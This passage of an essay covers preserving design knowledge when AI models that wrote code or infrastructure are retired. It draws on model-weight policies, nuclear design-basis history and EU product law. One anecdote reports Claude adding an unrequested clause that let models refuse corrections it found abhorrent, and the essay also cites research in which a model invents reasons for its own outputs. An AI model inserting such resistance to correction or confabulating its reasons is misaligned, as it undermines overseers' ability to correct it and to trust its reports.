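|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For at least the company's lifetime | Opus 3 only, so far | Not mentioned in its schedule |
| OpenAI | None in its retirement policy | Dedicated capacity for some customers | Stop with the base model |
| Google | None in its retirement policy | None, though a successor may answer | Appear to stop with the base model |
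| Open weights | Each owner can keep a copy | Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware | The owner keeps them |

### What has to survive besides the weights

To put a model back to work on an old program, an owner would need several things besides its weights.

| What must survive | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The model's code | Tells a computer how to combine the weights |
| The tokenizer | Cuts text into the units on which the developer trained the model |
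| Suitable chips, or software that imitates them | Runs the model, perhaps slowly |
| Settings and standing instructions | Control how long the model reasons, how much chance affects its output, and what it must always do |
| Tools | Let it read files, edit them and run tests |
| The session record and the original repository | Show what the model had in front of it |

Some of the settings and prompts used with models disappear sooner than the models do. Programmers could once set a model's *temperature*, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. Google deprecated this setting in July 2026. Anthropic removed it from the version of its programming interface dated 21 October, which now rejects requests that use it. OpenAI scheduled its store of reusable prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move the text into their own code. A company that forgot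 to do so may have lost the instructions an agent used to build its software.

Tools matter because they can influence a design. The May 2026 version of Google's Antigravity coding agent could change a file only by rewriting the whole file, unless it used general system commands. The September version can replace a range of lines, and Google planned to shut down the May version on 5 October. An agent that has to rewrite a whole file for every edit does better with short files. A maintainer in 2040 who wonders why a program is split into four hundred tiny files might find the reason in the manual for a discontinued tool.

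### What a revived model would know

A revived model would not remember the job, because working for customers doesn't change a model's weights. If somebody asked it why the payment program waits thirty seconds, it could only read the code and suggest a plausible reason.

Mowshowitz quotes a dispute about how much models know of their own history. The programmer Simon Willison says they know nothing of their development, use or deployment, and calls them "a stateless bag of floating point numbers", though he fully supports archiving weights. Janus, a well-known outside observer of Claude models, replies that a model learns a good deal during training about how it came about. Janus may be right, but the model wrote the payment program after training, so that knowledge would not help the program's owner.

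A model may be unable to explain a choice even while it is in service and has its notes. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes using Claude Opus 5.5 to write training documents meant to make AI models more willing to accept correction by people. Claude added a clause, which Lundqvist hadn't asked for, that let a model decline to carry out a change it found abhorrent, and the experiment failed. When pressed for an explanation, Claude said that neither its notes nor the transcript recorded a reason, and that it had most likely copied a common form of the idea. Lundqvist suspects that Claude's own trained views and a worry about misuse also played a part. This is one anecdote, and Claude helped to edit the account, but it shows that even a saved transcript may not record why a model wrote a particular clause.

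The complete session record could still bring the revived model much closer to remembering. A model calculates its internal state from its weights and the text so far. If an owner gives the same weights exactly the same text, including the system's instructions and any hidden reasoning, the model returns to almost the same state as on the day it wrote the code. The owner can also stop partway through the record and ask a question. Lundqvist did something like this with a copy of the session from just before the clause was discovered, and that copy had a correct idea of where Lundqvist worked. A successor model reading the same record would have a different internal state.

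The model might not be able to describe that state, however. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. In another test, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether the word was intentional. The model usually said it was an accident. When he also planted the matching concept in the model's earlier internal state, it more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason. Models seem to consult their earlier states to some extent, but they can also give a sincere-sounding explanation for something they never intended.

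### Running the original task again

A revived model can provide better evidence if the owner treats it as the subject of an experiment instead of a witness. It has the designer's habits and assumptions, and the owner can observe them without relying on its explanations. For the payment program, this would work as follows:

1. The owner restores the repository to its state before the model wrote the program.
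2. The owner gives the model the original request, instructions and tools, and has it do the job a hundred times.
3. The owner counts how often it chooses a thirty-second wait.
4. The owner changes one thing, such as removing another file that also uses thirty seconds, and repeats the hundred runs.

Suppose the wait is thirty seconds in 88 of the first hundred programs but in only 15 of the second hundred. The other file then probably explains the number, whatever the decision log says. If the figure hardly changes, the model may simply have a habit of choosing thirty. Small differences could be chance. For two sets of a hundred runs, the margin of error on the difference is at most about

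1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percentage points. The same runs could reveal blind spots. If none of the hundred programs handles a bank whose clock is wrong, the original author probably didn't consider that case, and a maintainer should test it.

The owner should not expect a retired model to repeat its earlier answers exactly. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab gave an open-weight Qwen model the same prompt a thousand times with the temperature at zero, which should remove chance. The model produced 80 different answers. They were identical for the first 102 tokens, then eight of the thousand responses gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "New York City" and the rest gave "Queens, New York". The answers differed because the server processed varying numbers of requests together, which slightly changed the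 rounding in its calculations. Horace He rewrote the calculations to avoid this, and all thousand answers were then the same, though the system ran more slowly. An owner who runs open weights can make that change, but a customer of a commercial service usually can't, and has to ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears.

These experiments seem a better reason to keep a model than its skill at reading code, since models in Lin's Build-and-Find study had almost no advantage in reading code by models from their own family. The experiments are much easier to do before the model retires, while its tools and settings still exist. Sixty days is enough to rerun a few important design decisions, but no retirement policy suggests doing this, and the owner would have to save the starting state of each job beforehand.

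### Asking stored AI what the founders meant

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman apply a similar idea to whole institutions in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all the work people can. The founders of a state or a church can leave a charter, but later generations have to interpret it, and their interpretations drift. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution with AGI could preserve its aims in much finer detail. It could store AI systems that understand those aims, protect the files against copying errors, and run the systems again when someone needs to know how the aims apply to a new case. They conclude that such an institution could competently pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

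This is a claim about what would be technically possible, not a recommendation, and it assumes that people can build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals they are given. The stored system also differs from a retired coding model in an important way, because its makers would have deliberately given it the founders' aims.

Suppose a town sets up a trust in 2040 to supply clean water to "residents" at a fair price. The founders spend months explaining their aims to an AI system, check its answers to two hundred test cases, and store it. In 2140 most of the water goes to machines that own property and pay local taxes, and the trustees disagree about whether these count as residents. They can start the stored system, check that it answers the two hundred cases as before, and ask it whether the machines count. Its answer would be an extrapolation, since nobody asked the founders about machines,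 but it would be based on months of the founders' explanations and not only on the word "residents" in the charter.

Such a plan works only if someone looks after the model weights. Anthropic's promise to keep them holds only while the company exists, and a buyer or a bankruptcy court might stop paying for storage. *AGI and Lock-in* largely avoids this difficulty by assuming an institution so powerful that no outsider could disrupt it, but a software company doesn't have that kind of power. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic could arrange for others to take over the weights if it closes. Several independent archives would be safer than one. Publishing the weights would preserve them more reliably still, but it would expose trade secrets and remove any control over their use.

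Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, thinks that Anthropic should not have made its promise. If a model turns out after release to have extremely dangerous abilities, for example in making biological weapons, the company may have to destroy the weights before somebody steals them or the model copies itself elsewhere. One reader proposed keeping such a model offline in a secure facility until a set deletion date, which would at least give researchers time to study it. The danger will be much smaller for most models, so it would be sensible to keep the promise but add an exception for emergencies. Either way, infrastructure owners should not rely on the model's survival, and should also keep the session record and the tests.

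The stored system may also be a poor adviser by the time anyone needs it. A model from 2026 will probably read a codebase much less well than one from 2046, which could study the same record and notice more. For software, the newer model can do the reading and design experiments that use the old one. Greater ability helps the water trust less, because it doesn't reveal what the founders wanted and may just make a system better at making its own opinion sound like theirs. But somebody would have to explain the world of 2140 to the stored system, and the disputes over Anthropic's retirement interviews suggest that whoever explains the question can influence the answer.

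Perhaps the hardest problem is that a faithful record of the original intention can stop people from changing something that ought to change. The B61's engineers worked to a requirement from the 1960s that had survived unchanged but was obsolete, and consulting a stored copy of whoever wrote it would only have confirmed the requirement. In software this danger is modest, since the owner can consult the old model and still do something else, as long as nobody treats its explanation as an instruction.

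The trustees may not have that freedom. If the charter gives the stored system the final say, the founders of 2040 will govern people born a century later who had no part in the decision. The founders could allow for change in their aims, so that the system would tell the trustees when to depart from earlier practice. But they would still have decided in advance how much could change, and the system would preserve any mistake they made about that. It would be safer to have the system advise and leave the decision to trustees whom the town can vote out.

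## Nuclear plants: keeping design knowledge for sixty years or more

An owner who can't count on consulting the AI model that designed their infrastructure is in much the same position as a nuclear operator. The World Nuclear Association's *Implementation of the Design Authority Within a Nuclear Operating Organization* (2017) points out that a plant will probably outlast the careers of its staff and designers. The industry and its regulators have therefore spent some forty years working out what an operator needs to know when it can't rely on the designers.

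In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first licenses a plant for up to 40 years. It can then renew the licence for 20 years at a time, and since 2019 it has allowed some plants to run for 80 years.

The 40-year limit on reactor licences came from economic and antitrust concerns, not from the physical life of a reactor. But designers then sized some parts for 40 years of use. An engineer assessing an extension therefore has to find out, for each part, whether 40 years is its design life or only the length of the licence.

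### What a design basis is

US regulations define a plant's *design basis* as the functions that each part must perform and the values, or ranges of values, that bound its design. NEI's *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (2000) reproduces the full definition, which allows these values to come from accepted engineering practice or from the analysis of an accident in which the part has to work. For a set of emergency batteries, the function might be to run certain valves and instruments for four hours after a blackout, and the bounding value might be the lowest voltage at which those instruments still work.

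Read narrowly, this definition covers what a part does but not why. *An Assessment of Design Control Practices and Design Reconstitution Programs* (Imbro, 1991), which surveyed six utilities and a reactor vendor for the NRC, reported that some utilities had read it that way and concluded that they didn't need the supporting calculations. Imbro's team disagreed. For example, someone who wants to connect another pump to the batteries needs the old calculation to find out how much capacity is left. Engineers call this remaining capacity the *design margin*, the difference between what a part can do, according to a test or analysis, and what its design basis requires.

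### Changes made without the reasons

In the mid-1980s the NRC began sending teams of engineers to examine single safety systems in depth. Imbro told an NRC meeting that the teams had repeatedly found that many of the design documents needed to modify a plant, particularly an older one, were not available. The survey gives examples from 1985 and 1986.

| Plant | What the operator did | What it had overlooked |
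|---|---|---|
| Fort Calhoun | Disconnected 2 of 60 battery cells to lower the charging voltage | The list of loads dated from 1979 and left out equipment added since |
| Arkansas Nuclear One | Dropped some check valves from the design because of operational concerns | Without them, a broken steam line and one power failure could empty both steam generators |
| Turkey Point | Halved the pressure at which an alarm warned of low backup nitrogen | Nobody had adequately assessed the effect on safety |
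| Pilgrim | Kept the reasons for an emergency cooling system in scattered documents | Training material contained errors, and some instrument settings were hard to establish |

The check valves at Arkansas resemble the waterworks' second stop command, which looked redundant until it was needed. But the reason for the valves was on file, because the NRC had approved the design on condition that it included them.

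Many operators started programmes to recover their design information, and the NRC at first relied on this voluntary effort. In 1992 the NRC published a policy statement urging every operator to check that it could show its plant matched its design basis. The next year it proposed asking operators to describe their programmes. All but one of the commenters thought the request unnecessary, and the NRC dropped the proposal. Meanwhile, it had cut back on the inspections that had revealed the problem.

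### Millstone and the demand of 1996

The voluntary approach broke down at Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut. In December 1995, after an investigation into the storage pool for used fuel, the NRC's acting inspector general said publicly that the operator might have refuelled Unit 1 in ways its licence and safety report did not allow. According to a report on the causes, Units 2 and 3 and the nearby Haddam Neck plant could have similar problems. In March 1996 the NRC asked the operator to account for those reactors too.

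*Request for Information Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.54(f)* (1996) reports that NRC inspectors found protective relays at Millstone 3 that did not match the design basis. At Haddam Neck, they found that the sizing calculations for the station batteries contradicted the safety report, and the operator had to take measurements and change the design.

Engineers at Maine Yankee had calculated the highest pressure an accident could cause inside the reactor building. They assumed the building would start at 2 pounds per square inch (psi) above the outside air pressure, although the plant's own rules allowed 3. Starting from 3, the calculated peak exceeded the building's design pressure. Each figure was on record, but nobody had compared them.

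Design knowledge can also be lost when operating procedures leave out the designers' assumptions. Designers assume that used fuel will cool in the reactor for a certain time before anyone moves it. A survey of refuelling found that many plants had no procedure to enforce this wait, so the design was sound only as long as staff happened to work slowly enough. Operators at 12 sites, with 23 reactors, had to rewrite procedures to include assumptions of this sort.

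On 9 October 1996 the NRC announced that it was writing to the operators of all commercial plants (NRC 1996). They had 120 days to describe, under oath, how they controlled design changes and to explain why they believed that their equipment and procedures matched the design basis. Any operator that had never tried to reconstruct its design information had to justify that as well. The agency expected each reply to take about 400 hours of work. It also sent out new inspection teams, for which it hired design specialists from two engineering firms, Stone & Webster and Sargent & Lundy (NRC 1997).

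Millstone 1, Haddam Neck and Maine Yankee had all closed permanently by the summer of 1998, partly for economic reasons. The consequences for the rest of the industry were milder. The NRC's *Causes and Significance of Design-Basis Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (2000) reports that the agency's staff concluded from the replies that operators had suitable programmes, and that the staff followed up only at particular plants.

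The same study counted more than 3,100 reports of design-basis problems from 1985 to 1997. The yearly number rose from 194 in 1995 to 563 in 1997, apparently mostly because people had started looking for them. Of the 449 problems that the study ranked by risk, 78% carried little or no risk. But three of the five events in 1997 that the NRC classed as possible precursors to a serious accident involved a design-basis problem.

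Operators named an error in the original design as at least one cause of 70% of the 1997 problems, and a later modification as a cause of only 14%. The problem was often a mistake made at the start rather than something forgotten later, just as the knowledge about Fogbank's impurity had been missing from the start. The original designers, if asked, might have confidently repeated the mistake. Missing documents made such errors harder to find, because operators couldn't check calculations they didn't have. This gives owners a reason to keep the design rationale even if they never plan to change anything.

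### Rebuilding a lost design basis

Engineers call the remedy *design basis reconstitution*. They decide which functions matter, search archives and ask suppliers for the related design documents, redo important calculations that are missing, and walk through the plant to check that it matches the documents.

Imbro's survey found two weaknesses in the early programmes. Only one of the six utilities began by systematically listing the documents it ought to have. Without such a list, a search turns up existing documents but doesn't show which ones are missing. Most of the utilities also gathered old calculations without checking whether they were technically correct.

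Imbro's team did not think operators had to recreate everything. If a reanalysis of enough pipe supports showed ample margins, for instance, the missing calculations for the rest could wait until someone wanted to modify those pipes. The team thought operators should first restore the documents that supported the plant's operating limits or that staff would need in an emergency.

*Design Basis Reconstitution for Long Term Operation of Nuclear Power Plants*, a 2023 report from the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives no prices but states that restoring the design basis of every system almost always proved too expensive, and that the plants that needed it closed instead. In most of those cases, a regulator had withdrawn the licence because the design basis was lost.

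The Swedish plant Forsmark tried something more limited. In 1992 a safety valve at another Swedish plant, Barsebäck, opened when it shouldn't have, and the steam tore off insulation that clogged the strainers of the emergency cooling system. According to Barsebäck's safety analysis, loose insulation would not threaten the cooling. Forsmark's engineers found similar problems in their own analysis and wondered what other problems it contained.

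From 1995 to 1999, the reactor's vendor wrote down the requirements for each safety function, from the whole plant down to single components, and Forsmark's staff checked them against the real plant. They wanted to show how and why the plant had been designed as it was, and to pass this knowledge on to younger engineers in both organisations. The specialists they needed were often busy with maintenance shutdowns, and reviewers complained of losing the overall view. According to the IAEA, Forsmark began using the documents as intended only years later.

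### The design authority

INSAG-19, a short report by an advisory group to the IAEA, describes a permanent arrangement rather than a one-off reconstruction. It was published in English as *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life* (2003) and in Russian as *Сохранение целостности конструкции ядерных установок в течение всего срока эксплуатации* (2015). Its premise is that many firms design a plant, and they hand over thick files when it opens but keep much of the specialised knowledge. Some of these firms will change hands or disappear over the following decades.

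INSAG-19 therefore recommends that every operator have a *design authority*, a body inside the company that must formally approve every change to the design. The authority needs access to all the knowledge behind the design, including a detailed understanding of why it is as it is, the experiments behind it, the designers' assumptions, and the means to reproduce their calculations. It must restore any of this knowledge that is lost. The group considers the authority's power to refuse a change especially important.

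Few operators know everything about every part, so the authority may assign an area to a *responsible designer*, such as the firm that supplied the reactor or the steam generators. Unlike an ordinary subcontractor, the firm takes on a formal duty to preserve its knowledge of that part and its competence to design it. The authority can't delegate overall responsibility, so it has to know enough to understand the firm's work and how it could affect the rest of the plant. The operator also needs a plan for when the firm leaves.

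In aviation, by contrast, the manufacturer holds the certificate for an aircraft's design and normally looks after the design for as long as the type flies. INSAG-19 predicted that nuclear power would move toward this arrangement if companies began to build identical reactors in many countries. Small operators would then not each need their own experts, but every reactor of a given design would depend on the survival of one firm.

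The idea has since become standard. The World Nuclear Association's *Design Knowledge and Design Change Management in the Operation of Nuclear Fleets* explains that the IAEA's safety requirements call for such a body. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) defines it as a function of the operator's organisation that is responsible for the design and has the knowledge to maintain it.

### What the authority must know to approve one alarm setting

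The nitrogen alarm at Turkey Point shows how much can depend on a small change. Compressed air operated the valves that controlled emergency water to the steam generators, with bottled nitrogen as a backup. Procedures and training assumed that the nitrogen would last 15 to 20 minutes, giving staff time to supply more, but a test showed that it lasted 6 or 7 minutes.

Take an invented plant with two reactors that share such a system. The alarm sounds when the nitrogen falls to 1,000 psi. It goes off too often, and the operators ask to lower the setting to 500. The valves stop responding below 100 psi. With one reactor using nitrogen, the pressure falls by 45 psi a minute, and with both it falls by 90. Staff need 8 minutes to connect new bottles. The time they have after the alarm is

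t = (P_alarm − P_min) / r

where P_alarm is the alarm setting, P_min is the lowest pressure at which the valves work, and r is the rate at which the pressure falls.

| Reactors using nitrogen | Alarm setting | Time after the alarm | Margin over 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 psi | 20.0 min | +12.0 min |
| One | 500 psi | 8.9 min | +0.9 min |
| Both | 1,000 psi | 10.0 min | +2.0 min |
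| Both | 500 psi | 4.4 min | −3.6 min |

An engineer who considers one reactor at a time would approve changing the 1,000 psi setting, and a test on one reactor would support that decision. The design authority should refuse the change, because a grid failure could shut down both reactors together. Whoever chose the setting had that risk in mind, but if their reason is lost, the setting will look overcautious.

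The authority also has to know where the 8 minutes came from. If a fully staffed day shift set that time in a drill, a night crew may need longer. If the plant later moves its spare bottles to another building, the alarm setting has to change, but nobody working on the storeroom would think to ask about the alarm.

Dependencies like that one have caused trouble. IAEA describes a plant that added booster pumps to its fire sprinklers. The designers followed the fire code, which did not permit relief valves in that position because a valve could fail and disable the pump. But the water system also cooled the plant, and the code for pressurised pipes required relief valves. Standing water near the steam lines warmed up, expanded and overpressurised the system. At another plant, replacement switchgear matched the original in form, fit and function, but took more than 140 milliseconds, instead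 of 100, to switch to emergency power, and failed its start-up test. The supplier could have matched the old timing by special order, but nobody had told it the timing mattered.

### AI in nuclear design and licensing

The best-known recent uses of AI language models in nuclear engineering involve documents. In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, announced that it would use Microsoft's AI to assemble the engineering and safety reports that licence applicants need. The software draws on existing material, and people check the result. The start-up Atomic Canyon has built a search tool for the records of the Diablo Canyon plant in California. Westinghouse has worked with Google on using AI to plan the construction of its AP1000 reactors, which people had designed long before.

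Programs were making some design choices well before language models existed. Optimisation software, for example, has for decades proposed how to arrange fuel in reactor cores. But people set the limits of the search, and engineers analyse the safety of the arrangement before the operator loads it. No nuclear plant designed mainly by an AI model is known to have been approved by a regulator or built.

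The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published joint guidance on AI in September 2024. It sets out considerations rather than binding rules, and advises developers to take more care where a failure would do more harm or where the AI acts with more autonomy. Responsibility stays with the licence holder. In the United States, an officer of the applicant must sign the licence application under oath, even if an AI drafted it.

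A model asked only to draft documents can end up making design decisions. Suppose a safety report must give a reason for the 1,000 psi alarm setting and the archive contains none. A model could write that the setting allows for instrument error, which is plausible, conventional and wrong, much like the guesses in Lin's Build-and-Find study. Once the invented reason is in a signed report, later engineers will treat it as the design basis, and may lower the alarm setting after fitting a more accurate gauge. A drafting tool should have to cite a source document for every reason, or mark the reason as missing.

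### Could a successor model be the responsible designer?

Suppose a start-up uses a model to design a cooling system in 2026. Licensing and construction take years, so the model's developer will probably have retired it before the plant opens. INSAG-19 calls for the operator to set up the formal process when it takes control of the plant, which would be too late to question the model. The design authority would have to start work during the design phase, while it could still ask the model about rejected alternatives and rerun its decisions.

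The model could not be a responsible designer in INSAG-19's sense, because it can't accept a duty or be sued for breaking one. The model's developer could sign a contract but knows nothing about the cooling system. The remaining candidate is the start-up, but its engineers may have approved the design without understanding all of it. In that case, a contract would require the firm to preserve knowledge it never had. Before accepting the design, an operator can test the engineers' understanding by asking them to reproduce a calculation and defend a design choice without the model's help.

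Human design firms are also less dependable than the comparison suggests. They can treat their calculations as trade secrets, and a vendor may see little profit in supporting an old plant. An operator whose contract gives it the complete record of the AI model's sessions could have more of the raw design history than a human firm would normally hand over.

Successor models could do much of the work of extracting design requirements from that record. In past reconstructions, junior engineers and even students did this from old files, and senior engineers checked their work. With models doing more of it, a thorough reconstruction might become affordable for plants that would once have closed. A successor may also improve on the original designer's analysis. The IAEA describes a safety building with a large water tank in its roof. The designers had modelled the water's effect in an earthquake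 in a way they considered cautious. Later software that could simulate moving water showed that waves might overload the structure, so the plant needed a baffle inside the tank.

But a successor that only reads the files can't find out whether they match the plant. The nitrogen at Turkey Point ran out early in a test, and Haddam Neck needed field measurements to resolve a question about its batteries. The design authority would need its own programme of tests and inspections on the actual equipment.

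It would also need a separate way to check calculations. US quality rules require someone other than the original designer to verify a nuclear design. A second session of the same model would be a poor substitute, and another company's model might share some of its faults. An established physics program, run by people who understand its limits, would be more independent, but it would also need to be used with care. In January 1996 the NRC restricted Maine Yankee's power partly because the operator had not shown that its accident-analysis program was reliable for every size of small pipe break.

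The authority's staff wouldn't need all the design knowledge the model had. According to the ONR, a design authority consists of the combined abilities of the people in its posts, and no single person has to know the whole design. But in the case of the nitrogen alarm, somebody has to be able to ask whether both reactors might need the gas at once, and to judge the answer. A successor model may well flag that possibility first. If it doesn't, and recommends the lower setting, staff who depend on it for all their knowledge of the system will have no grounds to refuse.

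## EU product law: who must maintain code an AI wrote

A nuclear regulator can require an operator to employ people who understand a plant's design, but most makers of software and electronics have been free to stop repairing a product whenever they chose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), usually called the Cyber Resilience Act, limits that freedom by requiring makers of products that connect to a network or another device to fix security faults for years after the sale. Its reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

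In July 2026 the European Commission published guidance on how it reads the Act. The guidance isn't binding, but the law firm Jones Day (2026) expects national authorities to rely on it.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

Under the Act, a manufacturer is a person or company that develops a product or has it developed, and markets it under its own name or trademark. An AI model can't be a manufacturer because it is neither a person nor a company. The model's developer doesn't become the manufacturer just because its model wrote the code, since the developer doesn't market the product. A company that sells a controller under its own name or trademark must therefore provide the same repairs whether an employee, a contractor or Claude wrote the firmware (the software built into the device), and the model's retirement doesn't change this.

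Anyone who makes a *substantial modification* to a product and supplies the result commercially becomes responsible as the manufacturer of the changed part, or of the whole product if the change affects its overall security. A modification is substantial if it affects whether the product meets the Act's security requirements or if it alters the product's intended purpose.

SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) explains that whether a change is substantial depends on its effect, not on the version number or the amount of code. According to the guidance, as quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, a security update may involve "significant technical changes" without being substantial. A complete rewrite that only reduced risk might therefore not count as substantial, while twenty lines that added a remote login probably would. Whoever judges the change has to know how the old code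 protected the product.

The Act leaves out much long-lived software. It doesn't apply to programs that a company writes only for its own use, so the bank's payment program with the thirty-second wait isn't covered. Medical devices and cars have their own rules. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), software that customers only access online is also usually outside the Act, unless a product needs it to perform one of its functions.

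### What a manufacturer owes, and for how long

The *support period* is the time during which a manufacturer must handle security faults. It must reflect how long people can be expected to use the product, and last at least five years unless the product's expected use is shorter. The Act's preamble mentions industrial control systems as products that often stay in use much longer. Before they pay, buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends.

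| Duty | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Fix security faults and test the product regularly | The support period |
| Keep each security update available | Ten years from its release or the rest of the support period, whichever is longer |
| Keep the technical documentation | Ten years from the sale or the support period, whichever is longer |
| Report attacks that exploit a fault, and severe security incidents | No end date |

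Updates must be free unless a business customer has agreed otherwise for a custom-made product. Orrick adds that a manufacturer must review whether new threats call for new tests, not just repeat the same ones at intervals. A company that inherits a model's test suite and runs it unchanged for fifteen years would not meet this duty.

When a manufacturer learns that somebody is exploiting a fault in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. Both periods start once a first assessment has established with reasonable certainty that the fault is being exploited. The manufacturer must also send a final report describing the fault and its severity within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These duties cover products that were already on the market, and SCHUTZWERK notes that they continue after the support period. Fines for breaking the main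 duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The rest of the Act generally applies only to products that a manufacturer first supplies in the EU from 11 December 2027, but these can include older designs. Orrick explains that the manufacturer need not redesign an old product if a risk assessment shows that its existing protection is good enough. For firmware that Claude Opus 4 wrote in 2025, the manufacturer would have to do that assessment after the model was retired.

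### The lighter rules for open-source software

The Act treats free and open-source software more leniently if nobody makes money from supplying it. An *open-source software steward* is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and keeps the project viable. It must have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities. It must report exploited faults only to the extent that it takes part in development, and severe incidents only if they affect systems it provides for development. Stewards have no minimum support period and don't face fines. A programmer who publishes free software as a private individual has no obligations under the Act.

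Anthropic gives Bun away and also builds it into Claude Code, a commercial product. Anthropic would probably be a steward for Bun and the manufacturer of Claude Code.

A company that builds free software into its product has to check that software with due care and handle its faults for the product's whole support period. The company must also report any fault it finds to the software's maintainers and share any fix it writes. If volunteers abandon a library written by an AI agent in 2031, a company that put the library into a controller in 2028 may have to keep fixing the library until 2043.

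### A controller that outlives its model by fifteen years

Suppose a company makes an industrial controller that its customers will use for 15 years. It has an AI model released in January 2027 write the firmware that year. The company sells the first controller in January 2028, and the model's developer retires the model in February, 13 months after releasing it.

| Period | What the company owes | What it may be unable to explain |
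|---|---|---|
| 2027 | A risk assessment, tests, technical documentation and a signed declaration that the product complies | Little, if its engineers question the model while it still runs |
| January 2028 | A controller without known exploitable faults, with support until January 2043 | Choices that nobody asked about during development |
| 2028 to 2032 | Fixes, tests, reports and up-to-date documentation | Why the model chose particular settings, since nobody can run it on the task again |
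| 2033 to 2037 | The same, because the five-year minimum is not enough for this product | What its engineers told the model, if they have left |
| 2038 to 2042 | The same, including keeping documents that are now more than ten years old | Which oddities were deliberate, after several later models have edited the code |
| January 2043 | A notice to users that support has ended, where feasible | The same |
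| 2043 to 2052 | Continued access to earlier updates for ten years after their release, and reports of any attacks it learns of | The same |

These dates are for the first unit. The Act's requirements apply to each unit when the manufacturer first supplies it, so if the company sells the same controller until January 2032, it owes support until January 2047.

An ordinary industrial controller isn't on the Act's list of products that need stricter checks. The company can therefore assess its own compliance, and no outsider has to examine the documentation before the sale.

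In 2036 a researcher reports that the controller accepts a stop command from anyone, without a password, for the first two seconds after it is switched on. The Act requires the company to deal with the fault without delay, and a successor model closes the gap in an afternoon. But the emergency stop buttons in some older factories send their signal as soon as the power returns and can't send a password. An engineer had mentioned this to the first model in 2027, and it left the gap so that these buttons would work. After the update, those machines have no working emergency stop for the first two seconds.

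If the company had noticed the gap in 2027, its risk assessment should have explained it, because the Act requires protection against unauthorised access where the risks warrant it. But the model explained the gap only in its session record, which nobody read.

### Which records the Act requires

The Act does not require a manufacturer to keep prompts or session records, or to record which model wrote the code. It also imposes no general duty to record the design rationale, though it requires reasons for a few decisions about security and support.

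| Record | Does the Act require it? |
|---|---|
| Prompts and session records | No |
| The identity of the model that wrote the code | No |
| Reasons for design choices in general, and rejected alternatives | No |
| A description of the architecture and how the software components fit together | Yes, where applicable |
| An assessment of security risks and how the design deals with them | Yes |
| Reasons for treating a security requirement as inapplicable | Yes |
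| The information behind the choice of support period | Yes |
| Test reports | Yes |
| A list of software components | Yes, at least the main ones |

The component list would show which libraries the firmware contains, but not who or what wrote them. Of the knowledge that Naur's "theory" combines, the documentation covers what the product does, much of how it does it, and only the security reasons for its design, which is far less than a nuclear design authority has to know.

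A session record could still become part of the required documentation, which must include all relevant details of the means the manufacturer used to comply. If a company relies on a model's security review as evidence that its firmware is safe, it would struggle to justify leaving out the record of that review.

Manufacturers may also have to write more documentation at first because the technical standards aren't ready. A manufacturer can mostly refer to an officially recognised standard if it follows one, but otherwise it has to describe its own solutions. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), no standard was recognised under the Act at that date.

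The preamble suggests, but does not require, that manufacturers consider releasing the source code when support ends, either to the public or to a company willing to keep fixing it. The recipient would get the code but not the reasons behind its design.

### Compensation for harm

The Cyber Resilience Act governs repairs and reporting. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), or Product Liability Directive, determines when someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products that come onto the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it covers harm to people rather than companies. If the controller injures a worker, the worker can claim from the controller's manufacturer, but the factory can't use the directive to recover lost production.

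The directive explicitly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The manufacturer is liable even if it was not careless. It can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist at the time of sale, but not if the defect comes from software or a missing safety update within its control.

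According to Chambers, claimants must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. That would be difficult for a worker who has never seen the firmware, so the directive helps in two ways.

Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective.

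A court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. In the emergency stop example, the worker might show that the button worked before the update and failed after it. The company would then need evidence of another cause, and would be in a weak position if nobody there could explain the start-up code.

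A claimant has three years to sue from the time they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product came onto the market, unless the claimant has already gone to court. The limit is 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. The last date for an ordinary claim is therefore

the earlier of (date of knowledge + 3 years) and (date of sale + 10 years)

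A worker injured in March 2037 by a controller sold in January 2028 has to sue by January 2038, ten months later. A worker injured in 2039 would have no claim under the directive, although the company owes security updates until 2043. National negligence law might still help them. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but an ordinary security update doesn't.

### Whether liability rewards ignorance

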